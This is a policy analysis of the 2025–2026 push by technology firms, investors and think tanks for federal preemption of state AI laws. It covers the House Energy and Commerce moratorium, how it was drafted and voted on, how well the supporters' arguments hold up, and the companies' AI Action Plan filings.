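# Industry and think-tank support for federal preemption of state AI laws in the House Energy and Commerce Committee

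## What the committee proposed and who supported it

Congress and the states can both make laws about artificial intelligence (AI), but the states have made most of them so far. In May 2025 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved a "moratorium" that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. It never became law, but members of the committee kept working toward a federal override of state AI rules through 2026. Technology companies, venture investors, trade groups and free-market think tanks supported these efforts. They all objected to the "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company operating nationwide must obey at once.

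### Preemption, and why this committee

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above any state law that conflicts with it. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, placed duties on developers, the companies that build AI models, and on deployers, the companies that use them in a product or decision, wherever the system counted as "high-risk". If Congress passed its own rules for lending software and explicitly barred states from enforcing theirs, a Colorado bank that screens loan applicants with such a system would follow the federal rules. Colorado's act would stay on the books, but the state's attorney general could no longer use it against the bank. Lawyers call this express preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) explains that federal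 law can also displace state law when Congress's intent to do so is implicit in the statute.

Unlike the bank example, the moratorium came with no federal AI rules. Colorado's duties would have lapsed for a decade with nothing specific to AI in their place, though ordinary lending and discrimination law would still have bound the bank. For that reason, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, a close reading of the clause for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treated the moratorium as a fallback from preemption proper that might be easier to defend in court. But state legislators who opposed it argued in a joint letter, reported by IAPP, that it was likely to conflict with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

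Energy and Commerce has a natural claim to this subject. It is the oldest standing committee in the House, and the Office of Congressman Russ Fulcher (2025), a Republican member, lists its business as energy, the environment, telecommunications, health care and other aspects of commerce. Software sold across state lines is ordinary commerce. Within the committee, the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade handles consumer protection, data privacy and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Privacy law and AI law already overlap. Zweifel-Keegan counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy statutes, most of which had provisions on automated decisions. Other House committees, including Judiciary and Science, also have claims.

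### The moratorium, clause by clause

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1* (2025), the Republican budget bill. It barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities and counties, from enforcing a law or regulation "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but state officials could not have enforced either the new laws or those already on the books. It is less clear whether a private person could still have sued under a state AI law, since the ban named only governments.

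Much of the clause's reach came from its definitions:

- For "artificial intelligence" the drafters borrowed the meaning in a federal statute of 2020.
- An "AI model" was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs.
- An "AI system" was any software, hardware, tool or data system that operates "in whole or in part" using AI.
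- An "automated decision system" was any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The process could come from machine learning, but also from statistical modeling or plain data analytics.

The last of these is the broadest. A conventional credit score comes from a statistical model, so the ban could have covered a state rule aimed specifically at credit-scoring formulas, even if nobody would call those formulas AI.

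The proposal had four exceptions. States could still enforce laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or ease its use, and laws that streamlined licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or reporting to speed its adoption. They could charge fees or require bonds if these were reasonable, reflected actual costs and applied equally to comparable non-AI systems. The fourth and most important exception protected laws that put no "substantive" requirement on AI. Such requirements covered design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees, plus a catch-all "other" category. A state could keep a substantive requirement only if federal law also imposed it, or if it belonged to a law of general applicability (one that covers conduct whether or not AI is used) and treated AI the same as other "models and systems" doing a comparable job.

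A state could still have prosecuted a fraud carried out with a chatbot under its ordinary fraud statute, but it could not have enforced a rule that developers of hiring software audit their AI products for bias. The drafting left many cases between these two in doubt. It compared AI with other software, not with a human doing the same work. An "and" joined the four exceptions, so on a strict reading a law had to satisfy all of them, though Zweifel-Keegan took them as separate. He was unsure what would happen to state biometric privacy laws, or to the dozens of state laws on government's own use of AI. Even *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favored the measure, left open whether general laws that only incidentally affect AI were safe. It expected courts to lean toward the narrower reading if they found the language ambiguous.

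The ban was to last ten years from enactment, with no provision for ending early if Congress passed its own rules. Some supporters thought this too long. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the committee that "No one wants this to go on for ten years," according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). Governor Polis, who backed the moratorium despite having signed Colorado's act, preferred two to four years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Obernolte was sponsoring a bipartisan proposal with a three-year term.

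House Republicans adjusted the wording before the bill reached the floor. The revised clause, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce". The revision also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed, among other things, enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

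### Why a budget bill

The moratorium was part of a reconciliation bill, a type of bill Congress uses to change spending and revenue. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, which Republicans could reach in 2025 without Democratic votes. Congress had told Energy and Commerce to find $880 billion in savings over ten years as its share of the bill.

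The obstacle was the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for "extraneous" provisions, two of which were relevant to the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending, revenue, or the terms on which money is spent or collected, or if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its policy content. Any senator may object to a provision on these grounds, and if the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The rule does not apply in the House, so the committee could approve the moratorium without meeting the tests and leave the problem to the Senate.

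Its drafters nevertheless prepared a defense. The same section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, presented the moratorium as protection for that investment. The implied reasoning was that differing state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the department to buy. The link is weak because the money was for the department's own systems, while the ban would have bound every state, whatever software the department bought. Senate Republicans evidently saw this weakness. Their June version, which Cantwell describes in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband funds, and a condition on spending is much closer to what the Byrd Rule allows.

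### What the 29–24 vote was on

The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 to send all of Subtitle C, "Communications", to the Budget Committee without amendment, according to the minutes in *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Accounts of the markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, often give this as the vote on the AI moratorium. But the subtitle also renewed the government's power to auction radio spectrum, which Axios (2025) listed first in its account of the vote. The energy and environment subtitles passed by the same 29–24 vote. The count therefore reflects party strength on a budget bill and shows little about what individual Republicans thought of state AI laws.

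The committee had come closest to voting on the moratorium alone shortly before, when Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, offered an amendment to delete it. He called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" and lost 24–29, Privacy Daily (2025) reported. Guthrie answered that Congress had to do its own bipartisan work on AI and create a single national standard. Members had little time to study the clause because Guthrie released the text on a Sunday and the markup opened that Tuesday.

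### From the House vote to the White House framework

The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22, 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise that would have kept a conditional version (Carnegie Endowment 2025). In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets the vote as a clear rejection of the ten-year ban that nonetheless left the pressure to centralize in place. By mid-November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption. Congress passed the defense bill without the preemption provision.

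President Trump acted on his own before that bill had cleared the Senate, issuing an order on December 11, 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order could not repeal state laws, so it relied on lawsuits and a request to Congress. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws in court, but no other agency met the order's March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Trump also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI rules but leave some subjects to the states. The law firm Moore & Van Allen lists these as child safety, most data-center questions and the states' own purchase and use of AI. In the resulting legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes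 Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry welcomed the framework because it would override state laws on developer liability and create no new federal rulemaking agency.

### The supporters and their interests

AI and technology companies had the most direct stake. At a Senate hearing the week before the markup, Ted Cruz of Texas asked four executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" "or some form of federal preemption". Supporters use "learning period" to mean a time-limited halt on new AI rules while evidence is gathered. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing provider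 CoreWeave agreed. Hendrix's account of the exchange shows support for a single national rulebook, but is weaker evidence that any of the four wanted this particular moratorium. As a developer, OpenAI stood to gain from having one set of duties for each model it releases and less exposure to state liability law. Microsoft both builds AI and sells it to other businesses, so it would also gain from lighter duties on its customers. AMD and CoreWeave had a less direct interest, through demand for chips and computing.

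Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm, was the most vocal supporter of preemption among venture investors. It speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups rather than the largest technology companies. Legal costs that are minor for Microsoft can consume a large share of a startup's cash, and venture funds make their money when a few startups grow very fast. The firm has also invested in two larger companies, OpenAI and xAI. Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC also supports preemption. He and Andreessen Horowitz both helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a national AI law.

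Trade groups represent many companies, including ones that only use AI. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told the House subcommittee the day before the floor vote that "a time out" to discuss AI at the federal level was important. The Chamber's members include companies that use AI in nearly every industry, and a state AI law can require new paperwork from them on hiring, lending or insurance. *Preemption With Precision* (2026), from the business software group BSA, pressed for federal action. BSA's members sell the same product in every state and would prefer to build it to one specification.

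The think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, do not sell AI, but they stood to gain influence. R Street analyst Adam Thierer had promoted the learning-period idea since 2024, and the Abundance Institute is a newer group that favors light regulation of emerging technology. Preemption could write their general preference for limited government into federal law and raise their standing with lawmakers and donors.

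The committee's Democrats opposed the proposal, as did the National Conference of State Legislatures and consumer and technology watchdogs such as Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the AI Now Institute. State lawmakers of both parties also objected, including Republicans such as Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reported.

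## The arguments for preemption and how well they hold up

Andreessen Horowitz published its case for preemption on February 4, 2025, three months before the committee approved the moratorium. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Matt Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, argued that Congress should govern how companies design and build AI models, while states continue to enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws. The essay covers the cost of differing state laws, the harm to startups, earlier acts of Congress and competition with China. Supporters also pointed to the number of state bills and the power of a few large states.

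Perault's division of labor would restrict states less than the moratorium, which would also have stopped them from enforcing most AI-specific rules on how businesses use the technology. The firm, a16z, still supported the moratorium, as Perault said later that year on its podcast *Who Regulates AI?*

### Compliance costs and startups

Perault's argument about startups has three premises:

1. Every differing state law costs a company something to follow, in legal advice, paperwork or changes to the product.
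2. Much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size.
3. Large companies can give the work to lawyers and engineers they already employ, whereas a startup may have no full-time lawyer and must pull engineers off its product.

One argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws protects large companies from small competitors, and that a single national rule would remove much of that protection. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, went further and called state fragmentation an "insurmountable barrier to entry" for startups.

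Suppose five states adopt different AI rules, and complying with each state's rules costs a company $200,000 a year. A company active in all five would pay $1 million a year, which is 20% of revenue for a startup with annual sales of $5 million and 0.001% for a company with annual sales of $100 billion.

Size thresholds can reverse the result. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which the law identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If all five states used the same threshold, the startup would owe nothing under those duties and the $100 billion company would still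 owe $1 million. Some duties apply regardless of revenue, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but few companies with $5 million in sales could afford to train one. California's legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Engine, a policy group for startups, reasonably warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules written for the biggest models still affect the small companies that build on them. A threshold in a frontier-model law also does not exempt a startup from laws on chatbots. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in the 2026 sessions, and at least a dozen became law. By its account, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide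 emotional support, and Oregon let individuals sue chatbot companies.

The example also assumes that the five laws have nothing in common. If the startup can reuse most of its work from the first state, so that each further state costs only $20,000, its total falls from $1 million to $280,000, or 5.6% of revenue. A federal rule as demanding as one state's would cost it $200,000, or 4%, so preemption would save it only $80,000. The moratorium would have saved the full $280,000, but only because it did not replace the state laws with a federal rule. The patchwork argument does not justify having no rule, since it concerns only the differences between rules.

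The figures in circulation mostly measure other things, so it is hard to tell how close real costs come to $200,000 per state. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cited an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but that figure is not based on American state laws. Crenshaw, who runs the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology program, reported that 65% of small businesses in a Chamber poll were concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state rules. CIO Dive reported that this share had risen 14 percentage points since 2024. The poll measured concern rather than spending, and the Chamber was polling on a cause it promotes.

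Government forecasts give some evidence of compliance costs, but a forecast for one state's rule cannot show what differences between states cost. California's privacy agency expected its rules on automated decisions to cost a startup tens of thousands of dollars up front and tens of thousands more in ongoing costs. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that economists called those figures too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable", and its author tried asking chatbots to play compliance officers instead. The App Association conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

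None of these figures measures what a startup has spent on obeying several states' AI laws at once. The Colorado AI Act, the usual example of an expensive law, can't provide that evidence either. A court paused its enforcement before it took effect, and in May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement based on notices and disclosures, Engine reported. The startup argument describes a real mechanism, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

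### A thousand bills

A simpler argument is that states are considering so many AI bills, each of which could add a duty, that companies will face an unmanageable number of rules unless Congress steps in. Supporters cited counts of 741, 900 and more than 1,000 at different points in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) gave 781 pending bills in March, and Andreessen Horowitz's podcast later cited 1,100. Some of the growth occurred because legislators kept filing bills as their sessions went on.

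Most of these bills did not become law, and most of those that did placed no mandates on private AI companies. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws over the full year in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, and 28 of those laws placed mandates on private companies. MultiState's slightly earlier *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorts the 136 laws passed by late November by what they do. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 bound only government bodies, and 26 contained no mandate, such as those setting up a study group. The other 26 bound private developers or deployers, but only five of these were broad. The rest covered narrow matters such as health insurance reviews or the use of nursing titles.

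Other trackers used narrower definitions and found the same pattern. *The State of State AI*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers bills that could affect private-sector AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposed the moratorium, used IAPP's list of bills that apply to private organizations in general. Hayden (2026) examined three years of enacted laws in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, and found rules for developers or deployers in only 12 states.

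| Count | Bills introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState: all AI-related bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144, of which 28 bind private companies |
| Future of Privacy Forum: bills affecting private-sector AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 |
| Consumer Federation of America, from IAPP's list: general private-sector bills, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
| Hayden: laws enacted 2023–2025 | not counted | 276, of which 33 regulate developers or deployers |

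Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills during the fight over the moratorium in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. Adler judged that about 40% were not really about AI, that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on developers, and that about 80% of state bills never become law. Applying those rates in turn to 1,000 bills leaves 600, then 60, then 12. This estimate is rough because bills that bind developers may pass more or less often than others.

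On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who supports preemption, first cited the 1,100 state AI bills as evidence of an "insane" volume of legislation. When asked how many of the bills went beyond the states' proper role, he said the "vast majority" were narrow and addressed local concerns.

The low counts can also mislead. One harsh law may cost a company more than a hundred harmless ones, and Tennessee's felony provision would matter to a chatbot developer even if it were the only AI law in the country. The numbers are also rising. MultiState counted 99 new laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, and Engine found more than 1,500 bills in the 2026 sessions. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a much higher number of private-sector bills for 2025, 589, from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Future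 of Privacy Forum's breakdown of the same organization's list, *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental*, puts only 10.5% of 1,033 bills under "private sector use". The gap probably exists because many bills filed under health or housing also bind private firms. These problems are a reason to read the laws one by one. Bill totals are the weakest of the five arguments for preemption because they are almost useless as a measure of burden.

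### One large state, fifty sets of customers

A developer usually releases one model for the whole country. If California attaches conditions to that model, the developer can leave California, build a separate version for it, or apply the conditions everywhere. The first two options are expensive, so the developer tends to apply the conditions everywhere, and California's legislators end up making rules for people in Montana, who cannot vote them out. Supporters conclude that rules on building models belong to Congress. Frazier compared state rules of this kind to letting California redesign the engine of every car, rather than set its own speed limits.

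Cars are an awkward example because California did something close to this. It set the first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, and when Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver to keep its own. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) observe that carmakers came to accept two standards but not more.

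The large-state argument also conflicts with the patchwork argument. If every developer follows the strictest large state's rules, they all face one standard in practice and avoid the cost of complying with fifty. Rules for frontier AI have moved toward a single standard. New York amended its RAISE Act to align closely with SB 53, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, although Illinois adds independent audits of large developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard.

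OpenAI welcomed this trend, which its global affairs chief called "reverse federalism". The company had opposed similar bills earlier, but it endorsed the Illinois one. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the three states' laws as steps toward a common baseline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, citing Politico, described the company's state-by-state lobbying for that baseline. Supporters of preemption were therefore right that a few big states could set the national rule, but at least one leading developer found that it could accept the rule and help write it.

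Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress should restrain a single state only if the state's rule is an outlier, is flawed in substance, and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. They think Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food met all three conditions. Experts broadly agreed that the food carried no added risk, about half the states had similar proposals pending, and Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a much weaker federal one within a month of its taking effect. When they wrote in September 2025, Colorado's AI act arguably met the first two conditions, but no other state had copied it. Colorado has since repealed the act. State laws on frontier AI now meet the third condition but hardly the first, since three large states have similar ones.

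The complaint about democracy still holds up, because a voter in Montana has no say over California's SB 53, however moderate it is. Illinois's audit requirement also shows that states can make a shared template stricter one at a time. These are good reasons for Congress to legislate on frontier models, but they don't justify preempting a state's rules for its own insurers or therapists, which the moratorium could also have covered.

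### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Perault pointed to telecommunications, where Congress set a national framework in the 1930s and updated it in 1996, and credited the resulting national market with American leadership in technology. The implication is that Congress should do the same for AI. But Congress wrote its own rules for telecommunications, so this is not a precedent for the moratorium, which would block state rules without replacing them.

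The closest precedent for the moratorium is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years, it barred states and localities from taxing internet access or placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. No federal tax replaced the ones it blocked. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, which supporters can cite as a success and opponents as a warning that temporary halts can become permanent. The analogy is limited because the act stopped states from collecting money, whereas the moratorium would have suspended rules meant to protect people from harm. The act also let states that already taxed internet access continue for a time, while the moratorium would have applied to existing laws.

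Fu and Phillips-Robins do not discuss that act. In the cases they examine, they find that Congress has typically replaced state law with a substantive federal rule and has rarely taken over an entire policy area. After a series of fatal crashes, Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 to run uniform airspace rules. After state labeling bills spread in the late 1980s, Congress gave food manufacturers a national standard for nutrition labels, but made it strict and let states enforce it. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

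Airline deregulation, an example used by critics of a moratorium, also gives the moratorium's advocates some support. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred states from setting rates, routes or services, so neither level of government controlled fares. Federal safety regulation of aircraft continued, however. Advocates can therefore find precedents for blocking state taxes or price controls without replacing them, but these offer little support for removing protective rules without a substitute.

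The Carnegie study and Perault both regard model development as a national market and the strongest candidate for federal rules, but they differ on urgency. Fu and Phillips-Robins found in 2025 that conflicting state rules on developers had not materialized, and judged universal preemption unnecessary for now. Supporters can reply with the study's own finding that Congress does best when it acts after conflicts begin but before state rules become entrenched, which leaves limited time to act. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that preemption may not bring the light regulation its backers want, since a single federal agency can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

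### The race with China

Perault's argument about China is a chain, and each step needs its own support:

1. State AI laws cost American developers money and engineers' time.
2. Those costs slow American models by an amount that matters.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable delay.
4. Users turn to Chinese products, and the United States loses its lead.
5. Losing the lead damages American security and prosperity.

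Perault wrote within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough and used it to argue that the danger was "our current reality". DeepSeek did show that a Chinese developer could catch up quickly, which makes the fourth step more believable, but it does not support the first two. American developers had hardly any state rules on model building to slow them down at that time, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, SB 53 was not yet law, and Colorado's act was still almost a year from its planned start.

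*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a faster developer gains a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away. Abiri also attributes DeepSeek's success to efficiency, reporting that training cost it about $6 million, on chips that export controls had restricted, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

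Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On a leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for China. Something other than state regulation therefore seems to drive the gap. But supporters of preemption can use the same figures to argue that when the margin is under 2%, even a small delay might be enough to lose it.

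Abiri's evidence on whether oversight slows developers is more mixed. China has binding rules for generative AI, and its mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. But most later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardized their paperwork. The Fortune piece concedes that Beijing's approach is not light-touch and attributes China's advantage to having one set of rules. Abiri supports the claim that good regulation can speed innovation mainly with evidence from finance, medicines and environmental standards. For example, British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40% faster. None of this evidence measures the effect of an American state AI law. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest, which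 fits Perault's point about startups.

On security, Abiri contends that racing to develop AI without safeguards spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, including to adversaries. Someone could accept this argument and still prefer that Congress, not California, write the safeguards. It is a much stronger objection to a moratorium with no federal rules than to preemption with strong ones.

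Events by late 2026 roughly suggest that state AI laws had not ended the United States' lead, although the more alarmed versions of the argument had predicted they would. SB 53 had been in force for almost a year, and Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) found state AI laws in effect across consumer transparency, health care and employment, with no comprehensive federal statute. The strongest public models still came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind.

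The check cannot rule out that the American lead would have been larger without those laws. Chip controls and investment also affect the gap, probably much more than the laws do. The laws were also new and fairly light. Colorado's replacement act and the Illinois frontier law had not yet taken effect, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away.

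## What companies and investors asked Washington for

Three months before the moratorium appeared, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy it published in July 2025. The replies came before there was a bill to support or oppose, so they are good evidence of what each company would have chosen. OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state rules on frontier models and for a federal arrangement to replace them. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models and did not replace the state rules.

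### The call for comments

President Trump ordered the AI action plan on January 23, 2025. A coordinating office for computing research under the National Science Foundation ran the call for comments on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) appeared on February 6 and invited companies, academics, state governments and anyone else to name the most important actions for the plan. Respondents had until March 15 to submit up to 15 pages.

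The notice suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, export controls and regulation. State law and preemption were not on the list, so companies that wrote about preemption raised it themselves. They had some reason to expect a favorable response, since one stated purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI companies.

The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments within a week of the deadline, and IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* put the figure at more than 8,700. The White House (2025) published over 10,000 in April. NITRD, the coordinating office, puts the final count at 10,068, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The total does not measure demand for preemption, since it includes comments on other issues, such as one from more than 400 Hollywood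 figures who wanted to protect copyright.

### Who asked for preemption, and of what

Fisher Phillips' *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation*, a law firm's guide for employers, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and two business groups, TechNet and the Business Roundtable, as pushing for preemption. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a news summary of the filings, added Uber and JPMorgan Chase. So did the wireless industry's trade group, CTIA (2025), in its own filing. The requests differed a good deal in scope:

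| | Asked for preemption? | State laws covered | What would replace them | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Voluntary partnership with the federal government | State rules weigh on American developers and help China |
| Google | Yes | Laws that affect frontier models | National framework for frontier models, focused on national security | Fragmented rules slow development |
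| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, in substance | Laws on building models | Existing laws against harm, with gaps filled | Startups cannot afford complex rules |
| Meta | Objected to fragmented state rules; no reported request | Unspecified | None reported | Higher compliance costs, less innovation |
| Microsoft | Accounts differ | Unspecified | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | No reported request | None | Wanted federal testing of powerful models | Not applicable |
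| Uber | Yes | Inconsistent state AI laws generally | Existing laws, plus rules for high-risk uses | Many of its uses carry little risk |
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | State AI laws generally | Oversight by existing banking regulators | Banking rules already cover AI |
| CTIA | Yes | State AI laws generally | Voluntary, risk-based approach where needed | Onerous and conflicting regulation |

Google worded its preemption request in two ways. In the summary of its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it asked for preemption of state laws "on frontier AI development". A few pages later, it asked for preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models", which is much broader. A state rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI does not regulate development, but it affects a frontier model whenever the chatbot runs on one.

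The broader wording might also have covered state liability law, because a court that held a developer liable under state law for a customer's misuse would be applying a law that affects frontier models. Google did not name state liability law as something Congress should override. It argued separately, in a passage about how governments in general should assign duties, that whoever controls a given step in an AI system's life cycle should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model.

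Microsoft's position is uncertain. Fisher Phillips counted it among the supporters of preemption, but PYMNTS mentioned no request about state law in its short summary of Microsoft's filing. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta spent most of its submission defending open-weight models. Anthropic asked for federal testing of models for cyber and biological risks and for tighter controls on chip exports. Neither Fisher Phillips nor PYMNTS listed Anthropic among those seeking preemption.

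In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote for Andreessen Horowitz that the federal government, rather than individual states, must lead in regulating a national market for AI models. They also argued that government should not regulate model development at all, noting that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does punish people who use one to hurt others. The combination is awkward because it would have given Congress sole charge of rules on building models while asking it to write almost none, which in practice is close to the moratorium, at least for developers.

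Companies that mainly use AI, such as Uber and JPMorgan Chase, would have gained little from a law that blocked only state rules on frontier models, because the state rules that bind them concern decisions about workers, customers and borrowers. Uber applies AI to transport and pricing, and JPMorgan runs more than 500 AI and machine learning systems. JPMorgan asked that companies outside banking meet the same standards as banks when they use AI to approve credit or detect fraud.

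CTIA's filing most closely matches what the House committee later produced. The group asked the administration to endorse preemption of state AI laws, without limiting this to frontier models, and to restore the government's power to auction radio spectrum. Two months later, the committee put the moratorium and the auction authority in the same subtitle of the budget bill. The match may mean little, since the committee handles telecommunications and the auction power had been on its agenda for years.

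### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI made the most detailed proposal and put preemption first among its recommendations. In the company's submission of March 13, Lehane (2025) offered the government a trade, which Insurance Journal (2025) summed up as relief from state rules in return for voluntary access to models. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. A developer, large or small, chooses to join a partnership run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a remodeled AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to test advanced models.
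2. The government learns about the developer's newest capabilities and risks, partly through testing at secure federal sites. It also examines foreign models for back doors and coordinates technical standards.
3. The developer receives classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information it shares.
4. The developer also receives "liability protections", including preemption of state regulations that focus on frontier model security.

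If federal testers found that a participating developer's new model could help someone attack a power grid, the government would share intelligence and tools for reducing the danger, but the proposal did not require the developer to use them or to delay the model's release. States could not enforce their own security rules for frontier models against that developer. The public would be relying on the developer's good sense and its wish to keep the government as a customer.

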